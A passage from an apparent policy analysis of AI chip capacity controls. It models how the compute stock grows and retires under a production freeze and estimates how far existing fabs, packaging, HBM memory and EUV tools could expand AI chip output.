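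Software can give the slower chips less to do. *HARP* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) divided a model between two V100s and four A100s. The V100s had 16.8% of the total computing power. When the software could divide the model into only eight parts, it gave the V100s 25% of the work, and they took 1.65 times as long as the A100s. Dividing the model into 128 parts reduced their share to 17.2% and made the whole system 40% faster. The largest cluster tested had 64 GPUs, so this does not show that the method works at frontier scale. *Zorse* (Guo, 2025) adds that different generations also have different amounts of memory, and that they may be connected by slow networks if they are in different data centres.

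Google has tried a looser arrangement in which groups of chips each train a full copy of the model and send updates to a central program without waiting for one another. In *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) tested it with four groups from each of two TPU generations, adjusting the number of chips in each group to allow for differences in memory. The slowest group ran 18% behind the fastest, and they varied the speeds of all the groups by a further 10% to make the test harder. When the groups were synchronised, so that all had to wait for the slowest, the system did useful work 84% of the time. With no waiting, this rose to 100%, but the model did worse on tests. A short, adjustable wait kept the system at 100% and brought the scores back to about the level of the synchronised run.

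This is good evidence that generations can be mixed, but the model had only 2 billion parameters, and the groups' speeds differed far less than those of an H100 and a GB200. Each group also has to hold the whole model, which would take many old chips for a frontier model.

### The 20-fold gap in inference

Patel has said that Blackwell outperforms Hopper by about 20 times in inference, when two Chinese models produce 100 tokens (short pieces of text) a second. A gap that large would make it hopeless to substitute old chips for new ones, but it shrinks at lower speeds. According to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar*, a GB200 produces 20 times as many tokens per dollar as an H100 when each user gets 100 tokens a second, 16 times as many at 77 and about seven times as many at 54.

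The gap in training performance between generations is two- to fourfold. On one product page, Nvidia advertises a 30-fold gain in inference and a fourfold gain in training, both for equal numbers of chips. Customers quoted in Nvidia's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* say they train two or three times as fast as on the previous generation.

The two gaps differ because a model writes its answer one token at a time. For each token, the chips have to read the model from memory and exchange results, and they can serve only a few users at once if those users want fast answers. In training, the text already exists, so the chips can work on many tokens in parallel and come closer to their peak speed. New designs have improved most where the old ones were weakest. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold.

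Old chips may not simply move from training to inference, because a company short of new chips could have good reason to send its old ones back to training. For example, a company might have 300 H100s and 100 GB200s, where a GB200 is equivalent to three H100s in training and 20 in fast inference. If it uses the GB200s for training and the H100s for inference, it has the equivalent of 300 H100s for each job. If it swaps them, it still has 300 for training but has the equivalent of 2,000 for inference.

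Reinforcement learning weakens this argument somewhat, because it requires inference to generate many attempts at each task. But no user is waiting for these attempts, so developers can generate them at lower speeds, where the H100 is at less of a disadvantage.

### Old chips in place of new ones

If new chips stopped arriving, a developer that wanted to match a four-month run on 100,000 GB200s, about the number OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra, would have roughly the options below. These assume three H100s per GB200 and use the power figures above. The A100 figures also assume 16-bit training, in which 3.2 A100s equal one H100 at peak speed, and 0.86 kilowatts per chip.

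| Chips | Months | Power (MW) | Electricity (GWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 GB200s | 4 | 187 | 540 |
| 300,000 H100s | 4 | 450 | 1,300 |
| 150,000 H100s | 8 | 225 | 1,300 |
| 100,000 H100s | 12 | 150 | 1,300 |
| 950,000 A100s | 4 | 810 | 2,300 |

Using H100s instead of GB200s would take about 760 gigawatt-hours more electricity, which costs around $60 million at 8 cents a kilowatt-hour. The GB200s would cost about $5.4 billion, based on Patel and Nishball's estimate of $3.9 million for a rack of 72. The extra electricity is cheap by comparison, but a site with 450 megawatts may be hard to find. The largest known AI data centre, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, has about 1,100 megawatts, according to Epoch AI.

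There are also enough H100s for the run. Nvidia shipped an estimated 1.5 to 2 million in 2024 alone, as Grunewald and Phenicie note, so the run would need 15–20% of that year's shipments. Getting 950,000 A100s for a single run seems much less likely.

Tripling the number of chips makes failures more frequent. Douillard and colleagues simulated clusters in which each chip fails once a year on average. With 300,000 chips training synchronously, the system did useful work 80% of the time, even though it could continue without the failed chips. Splitting the chips into eight independent groups raised this to 96%. With 1.2 million chips, the figures were 58% without splitting and 88% with it. Worn chips might fail more often than the simulation assumed.

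The H100s could be spread across several sites. In another simulation, reported by Douillard, Google's method cut the bandwidth needed between eight data centres from 198 gigabits a second to less than one. Google has also used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States. Developers could also add chips temporarily when other demand for them is low. When Douillard and colleagues doubled the number of groups for half of the training work, the run finished 25% sooner, whereas the standard method was no faster. Frontier models are far larger than the models in these tests, so a developer would take a considerable technical risk by training one this way.

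Training for longer is simpler, and it would make more sense if new chips stopped arriving. The nine-month limit on training runs exists partly because a developer that starts later can use better chips and algorithms and still finish ahead. *Empirical Evidence Against the Longest Training Run*, a LessWrong post, disputes some of the limit's assumptions but still estimates an upper bound of about a year if hardware and algorithms keep improving at recent rates. Without better chips, developers would have less reason to wait. But better algorithms would still make a long run outdated, and a company that trained for 12 months could lose customers to one that finished in four.

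Old chips could therefore replace new ones for a run the size of OpenAI's in 2026. Using them to keep increasing the size of runs fivefold a year would be harder. A four-month run would need 1.5 million H100s a year later and 7.5 million the year after that, nearly half of all the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025.

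## How growth and retirement set the compute stock

A developer that cannot buy new chips has to train on the ones that already exist. One equation gives the number that will exist in three or five years, based on how fast production has been growing, how much production continues, and how quickly old chips break or go out of use.

### The model

Let K be the compute stock and F the yearly production, both in H100-equivalents, and let δ be the retirement rate. The stock gains what the factories make and loses a fraction δ of itself each year:

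dK/dt = F − δK

Suppose production has grown at a constant rate g for many years. Production s years ago was then F·e^(−gs), and a share e^(−δs) of those chips still works, so they contribute F·e^(−(g+δ)s) to today's stock. Adding up chips of every age gives

K = F ÷ (g + δ).

Adding up only the chips made in the last T years, and dividing by K, gives their share of the stock:

share = 1 − e^(−(g+δ)T).

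Growth and retirement enter this formula only as a sum. Retiring old chips makes the stock younger, and so does adding large numbers of new ones.

Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the world's AI computing capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1. This is a continuous growth rate of g = ln 3.3 ≈ 1.19 a year. If no chips retired, 70% of the stock (1 − 1/3.3) would be less than a year old and 91% (1 − 1/3.3²) less than two years old. A retirement rate of 0.3 a year would raise these shares only to 78% and 95%.

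### Checking the model against chip sales

The growth estimate comes from Epoch AI's database of chip sales, which is also the best available check on the formula. Chip companies seldom disclose how many chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates the numbers. For Nvidia, it splits the company's reported quarterly revenue from AI computing among chip designs, using remarks in earnings calls, and then divides each share by an estimated price per chip. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said the company shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell GPUs outside China up to October 2025. Epoch AI's method gives 4.3 million and 2.5 million. The estimates for Amazon's chips are the least certain, and Epoch AI says most of its ranges extend about 1.5-fold in either direction.

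In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put cumulative sales at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The chips alone would draw over 10 gigawatts, about twice New York City's average consumption. The quarterly estimates total 16.5 million through September 2025. Chips sold in the final 12 months of that period account for 70% of the total, as the formula predicts, and those sold in the final 24 months account for 94%, slightly more than the predicted 91%.

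Gaps in the early data probably explain the difference. The database covers Nvidia from 2022 and Google from late 2022, but Amazon, AMD and Huawei only from 2024. Epoch AI says these last three made up less than 10% of production in early 2024, but in its own table they account for 25% of the computing power sold that quarter. If they had the same share in 2022 and 2023, the two-year figure would fall to 92%.

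Older designs contribute little to the total. Nvidia sold about a million A100s and A800s (a version of the A100 for China) from the start of 2022, and together they make up only 2% of the computing power in the table. Whether cloud companies keep them running for another three years therefore hardly affects the world total. The H100 and H200 make up 26%, although by January 2026 the H100 was bringing in less than a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*.

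Growth was roughly sixfold in 2023, as the first H100s met the demand that followed ChatGPT. It has been slower since 2024, at 2.5-fold a year by Epoch AI's newer figure, which makes g about 0.92. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but these are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before sales of Nvidia's next generation, Rubin.

If the stock grew 2.5-fold a year and no chips were retired, 60% of it would be less than a year old and 84% less than two. These percentages hold only if growth has been steady for years. The actual stock was younger in September 2025 because the surge of 2023 had made older chips a relatively small share of it.

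How much old chips matter also depends on the unit used to measure capacity. Capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, so at least 78% of it must be less than a year old. Old chips therefore matter even less for this kind of inference than the sales data suggest.

### Stopping production and freezing it

If production stops altogether (F = 0), the stock shrinks to e^(−δt) of its starting size after t years. At a retirement rate of δ = 0.3 per year, it halves in 2.3 years.

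At a constant retirement rate, a chip's age doesn't affect its chance of being retired. At the opposite extreme, every chip works for exactly four years and then stops. With this fixed life, the stock shrinks slowly at first after production stops, because most chips are young. After two years, only chips that were already more than two years old when production stopped have been retired, and 92% of the stock remains. After three years, 70% remains. These remaining chips were all made in the final year of production, and they stop working during the fourth year.

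Now suppose that production continues but stops growing. The factories keep making F chips a year, and the stock follows

K(t) = F/δ + (K₀ − F/δ)·e^(−δt),

where K₀ is the stock at the start of the freeze. The table compares these cases, with K₀ set to 1 and 3.3-fold growth up to the moment of the change.

| Years after the change | Growth continues | Production frozen, δ = 0.3 | Production stops, δ = 0.3 | Production stops, four-year life |
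|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 0.74 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 10.9 | 2.8 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 36 | 3.4 | 0.41 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 119 | 3.8 | 0.30 | 0 |

Even if production is frozen at its current rate, the stock doubles in the first year, because the industry has grown so fast that a year's output at that rate exceeds everything made before. The stock then grows more slowly as more chips retire each year, and it levels off at about five times its starting size, when all new chips go to replacing retired ones.

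The compute stock's final level is F/δ, or yearly production multiplied by the average life of a chip. This rule holds for any pattern of retirement. With a fixed four-year life, the stock reaches 4.8 times its starting size after four years and stays there.

The stock also ages during the freeze. With δ = 0.3, the share of the stock that is less than a year old falls from 78% at the start to 38% after three years, and eventually to 26%. This weakens the premise that frontier training depends on recent production.

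Both scenarios are simplifications. If fabs halted production, deliveries would continue for about four months because finished dies would still be in packaging and testing. A ban on new tools would not hold production constant, because existing fabs could shift more capacity to AI chips and make better designs.

Comparing a freeze with continued growth also overstates the freeze's effect, because some of that growth would probably not have happened anyway. Chip purchases in Epoch AI's table came to about $51 billion in the third quarter of 2025, or roughly $200 billion a year, and the cost of an H100-equivalent had halved in two years. If costs kept falling by 30% a year, producing 36 times as much in three years' time would cost about $2.5 trillion a year for the chips alone. Total AI capital spending was approaching $1 trillion a year in May 2026, according to Epoch AI. At the newer growth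 rate, production would rise 16-fold in three years and the chips would cost about $1.1 trillion a year, which is more plausible but still enormous.

Epoch AI's quarterly figures make it possible to estimate the effect of a freeze without assuming steady growth. If chips retired at a rate of 0.3 a year from the day of sale, about 13.3 million of the 16.5 million H100-equivalents sold by September 2025 were still working. If sales had then been frozen at their current rate of 15.6 million a year, the stock would still have grown to 36 million after three years, 2.7 times its starting size, and would eventually have approached a limit of 52 million.

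### When chip lifetimes matter

Published estimates of how long AI chips last imply very different values of δ. The investor newsletter MBI Deep Dives argues in *Why I don't worry (as much) about big tech's depreciation schedule* that moving old chips to less demanding work extends their lives to six or seven years, which implies a δ of about 0.15. According to Blockworks' *The useful lives of machines*, Michael Burry expected chips to be obsolete in two or three years, and a two-year life implies a δ of 0.5. Epoch AI assumes three to six years for Nvidia's chips.

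| Growth before the change | δ | Stock under one year old at the change | Left 3 years after a halt | Stock after a 3-year freeze | Final stock under a freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold | 0.15 | 74% | 64% | 3.9× | 9.0× |
| 3.3-fold | 0.3 | 78% | 41% | 3.4× | 5.0× |
| 3.3-fold | 0.5 | 82% | 22% | 2.9× | 3.4× |
| 2.5-fold | 0.15 | 66% | 64% | 3.2× | 7.1× |
| 2.5-fold | 0.3 | 70% | 41% | 2.8× | 4.1× |
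| 2.5-fold | 0.5 | 76% | 22% | 2.4× | 2.8× |

Before the change, the retirement rate, δ, has little effect on the stock. At 3.3-fold annual growth, a δ of 0.3 makes the stock only 20% smaller than it would be if chips lasted forever, and growth makes up that difference in just over two months. Epoch AI does not subtract retirements from its totals, which is reasonable because the resulting error is smaller than the uncertainty in the sales figures.

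After a halt, the same choice changes the share of the stock that survives three years from about a fifth to nearly two thirds. Under a freeze, the choice takes longer to matter. With 3.3-fold growth, the stock after three years is between 2.9 and 3.9 times its starting size, but its final level is between 3.4 and 9 times. The Burry dispute therefore matters less to someone who wants a freeze to work within three years than to someone who expects to keep it in place for ten.

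Some investors believe companies already spend more on replacing retired hardware than on adding capacity. A commentator quoted by Fortune (2026) said that most of the large cloud companies' AI spending is for maintenance, because they must replace an immense share of their equipment each year just to keep the same capacity. Research Affiliates, an investment firm, calculates that if hardware has an economic life of two years, more than four fifths of spending goes to replacement.

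The sales data do not support this as a description of 2025. If chips last three years, those due for replacement in the third quarter of 2025 were sold in the third quarter of 2022. They cost about $2.7 billion, or 5% of what buyers spent on chips in the later quarter, and provided less than 2% as much computing power as the new chips. Even if chips last only two years, those due for replacement cost only a fifth as much as the new ones. Missing data for the smaller designers make these shares somewhat too low, but the true shares would still be far below four fifths.

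In the growth model, replacement takes the fraction δ/(g + δ) of production. At δ = 0.5, this fraction reaches four fifths only if production grows by no more than about 13% a year. Research Affiliates instead asks how much a company must spend to keep its competitive position, and a rival's better chips can force it to spend while its own still work. That may be the right measure for shareholders, but an outclassed chip can still do as many operations a second as when it was new.

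The investors' description would become accurate after a freeze. At δ = 0.3 and 3.3-fold growth before the freeze, replacing retired chips would take 20% of production on the first day of the freeze and 67% after three years.

The rule of thumb that a three-year life means replacing a third of the stock each year holds only when the stock contains as many old chips as new ones. With a fixed three-year life and 3.3-fold annual growth, only about 3% of the stock retires each year because so few chips are old enough. The retirement rate of a young, growing stock is therefore a bad guide to the rate once growth ends.

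### Retirement in two economic models

*GATE* uses the same stock equation, with production equal to investment multiplied by computing power per dollar. It sets δ at a constant 0.3, rounded down from 0.36, which is the inverse of the 2.8-year average life it takes from the Titan study.

*GATE* justifies the rate δ in two ways that do not fit together well. The appendix derives it from breakdowns alone, while the main text also attributes it to obsolescence. If an owner switches off an obsolete chip, the stock shrinks. But if the chip is only slow compared with newer ones, the equation already accounts for this by counting the newer ones as more computing power, so subtracting the old chip counts the same progress twice. Because δ is fixed, owners in *GATE* also cannot respond to a shortage by keeping their chips longer.

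*GATE* tracks effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms, and it applies those improvements to old chips as well as new ones. If AI chip production stopped worldwide, effective compute would grow at the rate of software progress minus δ. Software progress starts at 0.7 a year in *GATE*, so effective compute would at first keep growing at 0.4 a year. This growth would not last, because *GATE* assumes that further software gains become harder to find. Still, after a halt, the number of operations available for training could fall for some time while developers got more out of them.

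*The macroeconomics of AI capacity* (Rice, 2026) models an economy with two kinds of capital, one of them short-lived AI hardware. After a disturbance, AI capacity closes half the distance to its long-run level in about seven quarters, whereas conventional capital takes roughly a decade to adjust. The seven-quarter half-life depends on how owners change their spending as well as on retirement, so it isn't a direct estimate of how long chips last. If retirement alone produced it, the retirement rate δ would be ln 2 ÷ 1.75, or about 0.4 a year.

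Rice's results apply to an economy near its long-run balance, where most purchases replace old hardware. There, a modest change in gross spending causes large swings in measured AI investment but changes the stock only a little. In 2025, one year's purchases made up most of the stock, so a cut in spending would have affected the stock much faster. The long-run results are a better guide to conditions some years into a freeze. Rice finds that a compute tax of two percentage points would lower the long-run stock of AI hardware by about a fifth. Short-lived hardware is sensitive to such a tax because its owners must keep replacing it.

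### Why scarcity slows retirement

The scenarios so far keep δ the same before and after the control, which is probably their least realistic assumption. Apart from breakdowns, chips leave service because their owners decide to switch them off or replace them. If new chips became scarce, rents would rise and replacements might not be for sale, so owners would have more reason to keep old chips running. They would also have more reason to repair broken servers, or to strip one for parts to keep another going.

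Suppose a freeze lowers the retirement rate from 0.3 to 0.1. Assuming 3.3-fold growth before the freeze, as above, the stock then grows 4.6-fold in three years instead of 3.4-fold, and 9.8-fold in ten years instead of 4.8-fold. If production stops altogether, the same drop in retirement leaves 74% of the stock after three years instead of 41%, and the stock takes 6.9 years to halve instead of 2.3. Slower retirement therefore weakens both a freeze and a full stop, and it weakens a freeze more the longer the freeze lasts.

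Scarcity already appeared to be having this effect in 2026. H100 rents had held up far better than Burry's argument implied, and Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Blockworks cites an estimate by the analyst Azeem Azhar that AI computing outside China earned $25 billion in the first quarter of 2026, compared with $21 billion of depreciation. This is weaker evidence, because revenue also has to cover electricity and staff, and an industry-wide total cannot show whether the oldest chips cover their costs. But it suggests that owners were not about to scrap working equipment in large numbers.

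If the retirement rate δ was already low in 2026, a control could not lower it as much. This does not strengthen the case for capacity controls, because the table's rows with low retirement rates would then be the realistic ones from the start.

If a freeze allowed better chip designs, owners would still have some reason to replace old chips, particularly at sites that could not get more electricity. In a shortage, though, the replaced chips would be worth selling to someone with spare power, so they would stay in the stock.

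Physical failure limits how low the retirement rate δ can go. The failure rates in Meta's training clusters, roughly 3% to 9% a year, would allow a δ of 0.1 or less, but they come from young hardware. With 3.3-fold annual growth and δ = 0.3, the average age of the stock, weighted by computing power, is 1/(g + δ), or eight months. In a frozen stock with δ = 0.1, it would eventually approach ten years. Nobody has run a Blackwell chip for even four years, and a hidden fault like Titan's corroding resistor could take years to appear.

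## What existing fabs can produce without new capacity

Even if AI chip production stopped growing, the compute stock would nearly triple in three years, because a year's production is so large compared with the existing stock. But a ban on new fabs and tools would not hold production constant. Chipmakers could still make more AI chips, and more powerful ones, with the machines they already have. The possible increase depends on three factors:

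AI output = wafers made × share given to AI × computing power per wafer.

Yearly AI output, measured in computing power, equals the number of wafers produced (adjusted for defective dies), times the share used for AI chips, times the computing power per wafer. Because these factors multiply, moderate gains in each have a large combined effect. If fabs made 10% more wafers, doubled the share used for AI chips and got 35% more computing power from each wafer, AI output would roughly triple (1.1 × 2 × 1.35 ≈ 3). A ban on new tools mainly affects the number of wafers. It does not affect the share used for AI chips, and it affects computing power per wafer only where better chips need new tools.

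### More wafers from the same tools

A fab running below full capacity can make more wafers immediately. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, puts the utilisation of TSMC's 3 nm lines at about 70% in early 2025 and near or above 100% since late 2025. A rise from 70% to 100% would increase output by about 43% without new tools.

Fabs can use this reserve only once, though. TSMC exceeded 100% utilization partly by delaying maintenance, which it will eventually have to catch up on. The full reserve would have been available at the start of a freeze on new capacity in early 2025, but little of it would have remained at 3 nm if the freeze had begun in late 2026.

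Fabs can also get more chips from the same wafers by reducing defects. Raising the proportion of working dies from 70% to 85%, for example, would yield 21% more chips. Such gains come mostly while a process is new, so they would help TSMC's 2 nm lines, which began volume production in late 2025, more than its older lines.

### Wafers moved from phones and PCs

The four largest American designers of AI chips used about 11% of the world's leading-edge logic wafers in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI. Most of the rest went into phones, PCs and networking equipment. Fabs made 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers at 3 to 5 nm in the period that supplied 2025's AI chips, so the four designers used roughly 350,000 to 420,000 of them. In principle, AI chip production could have grown ninefold before using up the supply of logic wafers.

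Patel argued in early 2026 that no more fab capacity could be shifted from phones and PCs to AI. Nvidia had already become the largest customer of both TSMC and the memory maker SK Hynix.

Other parts of Patel's account, however, suggest that existing fabs could make more AI chips. Apple used most of TSMC's 3 nm capacity in 2025 but is moving to 2 nm, which frees 3 nm wafers for AI chips. Patel also expected rising memory prices to cut phone sales from about 1.1 billion a year to 800 million in 2026 and 500 to 600 million in 2027, which would reduce demand for phone processors.

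TSMC's revenue shows that phone chips still take up a good deal of its capacity. They brought in 26% of revenue in the first quarter of 2026 (TSMC, *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026), 22% in the second (TSMC, *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026) and 21% in the third (张, *台积电法说会*, 2026, with a Chinese transcript of the October call). But total revenue rose from $35.9 billion to $46.7 billion over the same period, so phone revenue stayed at roughly $9 to $10 billion a quarter. The falling share therefore reflects growth in TSMC's other business rather than a large cut in phone chip production.

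Most of that growth came from high-performance computing (HPC), a category that includes AI chips, ordinary processors and networking chips. HPC's share of revenue rose from 61% to 68%. If TSMC gave all its phone capacity to HPC, and each wafer brought in the same revenue as before, HPC revenue would rise by 31% (21 ÷ 68), far short of ninefold. Larger gains would require making fewer of the other HPC products, but some of these are hard to give up because AI data centres need them too. TSMC reported rising demand for ordinary processors to support AI agents.

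AI's share of wafers was probably well above 11% by 2026. Patel estimated that a gigawatt of data-centre capacity built with Nvidia's Rubin chips needs about 61,000 logic wafers, and that about 20 gigawatts would come online in the United States in 2026. That implies 1.2 million wafers, or 35–38% of the 2025 supply. The estimate is rough, because many of the chips installed in 2026 were older designs and Patel may count processors and networking chips that Epoch AI leaves out. Still, it suggests that much of the reserve in Epoch AI's figures was used up within a year. Patel's claim seems about right for 3 nm lines in the short run, but too strong for advanced logic as a whole.

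Long-term contracts also slow the shift of existing capacity to AI chips. According to CNAS, TSMC reserves capacity for customers with a long record of steady orders, such as Apple, even when others would pay more. AI companies also can't take over a phone maker's 2 nm wafers until they have chips designed for that process, and designing them takes more than a year. Under a long freeze, contracts would expire and designers would have time to adapt, so these obstacles would matter less each year.

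### Better designs and newer nodes

Computing power per wafer has also been rising. *Compute Forecast* (Dean 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, assumes that computing power per unit of chip area will grow 1.35-fold a year, in line with a historical trend from Epoch AI. Larger chips do not count as progress on this measure, because they use more of the wafer.

Dean, writing as romeo on the forum LessWrong, later attributed most of the trend to transistor density, which improved about 1.25-fold a year, and a smaller part to Nvidia's designs, which added about 1.1-fold a year. Designers can improve a chip without changing the fab, but a denser process usually needs different tools. If a capacity control froze every line at its present node, 1.1-fold annual growth would therefore be a better estimate than 1.35-fold.

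Even with new tools, density may improve more slowly than before. TSMC expects A14, the successor to its 2 nm process, to fit nearly 20% more circuitry into the same area when volume production starts in 2028. That is only about 6–9% a year over the two to three years between the start of 2 nm production and the start of A14 production.

A chipmaker can also convert an old line to a newer node without a new building. In 2026 TSMC was converting 5 nm tools in Taiwan to make 3 nm chips, and shifting work among its 7, 5 and 3 nm lines to use spare capacity. TSMC said it also planned to close Fab 2 and Fab 5, two old fabs that make smaller wafers, and use the space to support leading-edge production.

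A converted line may make fewer wafers because a newer process takes more steps. Dean estimates that moving from TSMC's 4 nm process, a refined version of 5 nm, to 3 nm gives 1.7 times the computing power. With that gain per wafer, conversion increases the total computing power a line produces as long as its wafer output falls by less than 41% (1 − 1/1.7).

TSMC's revenue from 3 nm wafers grew by roughly 70% between the first and third quarters of 2026, judging by that node's share of wafer revenue. None of the new 3 nm fabs it had announced had begun volume production by then. Some of the growth may reflect higher prices, and TSMC was also buying new tools for its existing buildings. A strict freeze would have stopped those purchases, so the 70% is a better estimate of how much production existing buildings can add than of how much existing tools can add.

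Older lines could make AI chips too. Nvidia's A100 is a 7 nm chip, and Epoch AI did not include 7 nm wafers in the supply it counted. Patel doubts that AI companies will return to 7 nm at scale, because weaker chips must exchange more data with one another and use more power. But he thinks it could happen if compute became valuable enough, and a freeze on newer lines would make compute more valuable.

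### A three-year freeze

Suppose the number of wafers stays constant for three years. AI's share rises from 11% to 50%, and computing power per wafer grows 1.35-fold a year. AI output then grows by

(50 ÷ 11) × 1.35³ = 4.55 × 2.46 ≈ 11.2 times.

This is about 2.2-fold a year, not far below the 2.5-fold growth in quarterly sales since 2024, so someone looking only at chip sales might hardly notice the freeze. The result depends heavily on its assumptions, as the table shows.

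| AI's share of wafers | 1.1-fold a year per wafer | 1.2-fold | 1.35-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 11% | 1.3× | 1.7× | 2.5× |
| 11% to 30% | 3.6× | 4.7× | 6.7× |
| 11% to 50% | 6.1× | 7.9× | 11.2× |
| 35% to 50% | 1.9× | 2.5× | 3.5× |

If AI already took about 35% of the wafers in 2026, the last row is closer to that year's conditions. In that case, output would grow at most 3.5-fold over the three years, compared with 16-fold if it kept growing 2.5-fold a year.

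Rising output has a large effect on the compute stock. With 2.5-fold annual growth before the freeze and an annual retirement rate of 0.3, the stock would grow 12-fold in three years if output rose 11-fold at a steady rate over that period. It would grow 2.8-fold if output stayed constant, and 16-fold without a freeze. On these assumptions, a freeze on logic capacity would leave the stock only about a quarter smaller after three years if output rose 11-fold.

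Growth would then slow. Going from 50% of the wafers to all of them could only double output once more, and would leave none for phones, cars or the processors inside AI servers. After that, output could grow only as fast as computing power per wafer. The 11-fold increase also requires enough packaging and memory for all the extra chips.

### Packaging and memory

Packaging and memory have far less spare capacity than logic. The four designers used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS packaging in late 2024 and early 2025, and still used 80–85% of it after TSMC expanded capacity. Epoch AI's estimate for all of 2025 is higher, at more than 90%, partly because it includes the earlier shortage and counts components that Nvidia and AMD held in stock. The four designers also used nearly all the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the second half of 2025.

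If a freeze covered packaging, the four designers could increase their share of packaging capacity only about 1.2-fold, even by taking all of it. If computing power per packaged wafer grew 1.35-fold a year, their output would then triple in three years (1.2 × 2.46), compared with 11-fold growth if only logic capacity were frozen.

Packaging was limiting production again in 2026. In May, CNAS cited a description of CoWoS packaging as "tight but easing", but also noted that a packaging shortage had reportedly led analysts to cut their forecast of Google's 2026 chip production from 4 million to 3 million. In July, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told analysts that packaging was so tight that it limited his customers' growth.

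HBM would be an even tighter limit, because better chips need more of it. Nvidia's GB200 has 2.5 times the H100's computing power but also 2.3 times its memory, so computing power per gigabyte rose only about 9%. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, compared with the GB200's 186. If the supply of HBM stopped growing, better designs would raise output very little unless designers fitted less memory to each chip, which would require splitting large models across more chips.

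Memory makers can, however, shift production from ordinary memory to HBM. Both are dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the working memory in phones and computers, and both start on similar wafers, though HBM also needs equipment to connect and stack the dies. According to CNAS, HBM takes three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM. The wafers used for one GB200's HBM could therefore have supplied 560 to 740 gigabytes of ordinary DRAM, enough for 47 to 62 iPhones at Patel's figure of 12 gigabytes each.

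Falling phone sales could free significant memory capacity. If the world made 300 million fewer phones in a year, with 6 gigabytes each, memory makers could use the freed wafers to make 450 to 600 million gigabytes of HBM. That would be enough for 2.4 to 3.2 million GB200s, or 6 to 8 million H100-equivalents. The chip companies were selling about 15.6 million H100-equivalents a year in late 2025, so this would add production equal to 40–50% of that rate. But AI servers also use ordinary DRAM, which would take some of the freed wafers.

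It is unclear how much ordinary DRAM remains to convert. CNAS reports that AI already accounts for most DRAM demand, but Patel said two months earlier that consumer devices accounted for more than half of memory demand. He may have been including flash storage, and phones and PCs use a larger share of flash than of DRAM. The shrinking phone market may also free less memory than Patel expected, because analysts cited by CNAS projected a 13% decline in 2026, about half of what he projected.

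Other kinds of fab are much harder to convert. Patel said that a logic or flash-storage fab cannot quickly switch to making DRAM, because the mix of tools is so different. Even moving a DRAM fab to its next process takes a lot of retooling.

AI chips could use ordinary DRAM instead of HBM, which would avoid the three- to fourfold penalty in wafers. But a stack of the latest HBM moves about 2.5 terabytes a second, while ordinary DRAM along the same length of the chip's edge moves 64 to 128 gigabytes. The chip's logic would spend most of its time waiting for data when running a model. Patel doubts that customers would accept the slower answers, since AI companies could already sell slower, cheaper service and mostly don't.

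If a freeze covered logic, packaging and memory, including the equipment that stacks HBM, HBM would probably limit AI production first. If memory makers could still add stacking equipment, they could shift ordinary DRAM production to HBM, and packaging would probably be a tighter limit than HBM. Logic would be the last to limit production, except at 3 nm, where the lines are already full.

Packaging may also be the easiest part of a freeze to get around. Patel describes it as much simpler than making the chips, and TSMC expanded its CoWoS packaging capacity roughly fivefold in two years. Intel offers a rival method, EMIB-T. Wei said he would welcome its success, because more packaging elsewhere would let TSMC sell more wafers.

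### How far the installed EUV tools would go

Some supporters of capacity controls would rather limit EUV tools, since only ASML makes them. Patel's figures give a rough idea of what the installed ones could do. He estimated that a gigawatt of data-centre capacity with Rubin chips needs 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, 6,000 at 5 nm and 170,000 wafers of DRAM. A 3 nm wafer goes through an EUV tool about 20 times, which makes 1.1 million passes, and the other wafers bring the total to roughly 2 million. A tool that handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time can make

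75 × 0.9 × 8,760 ≈ 590,000 passes a year.

Making a gigawatt of chips a year therefore takes about 3.4 EUV tools, which Patel rounds up to 3.5. Chipmakers had 250 to 300 of these tools in early 2026. If they used all of them for AI, they could make 71 to 86 gigawatts of chips a year, around four times the 20 gigawatts that Patel expected the United States to add in 2026.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said he wants a gigawatt of new capacity every week by 2030. That would take about 182 EUV tools, or 61–73% of those already installed. The installed tools could in principle meet even this target, but few would be left for other uses.

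The limit from wafers is lower. A fab needs etching and deposition tools as well as EUV tools, and an EUV tool in a memory fab can't easily make up for a shortage in a logic fab. Making 71 gigawatts of Rubin chips a year would take 3.9 million wafers at 3 nm, more than the 3.2 to 3.5 million that the world's fabs made at 3 to 5 nm for 2025's supply. If all of those had been 3 nm wafers for Rubin systems, they would have been enough for 52 to 57 gigawatts. If AI got half of them, that would be enough for 26 to 29 gigawatts a year, not far above the 2026 figure.

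A freeze on EUV tools would matter more by the end of the decade. According to Patel, ASML can make about 70 a year, rising to 80 in 2027 and just over 100 by 2030. Chipmakers would then have about 700 tools by 2030, enough to make 200 gigawatts of AI chips a year if they used them for nothing else. A freeze in early 2026 would have kept the maximum well under half of that. ASML may exceed Patel's figures, since an analyst on TSMC's July call said ASML had just announced an expansion of its EUV capacity for 2028.

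### Repairs, upgrades and replacements

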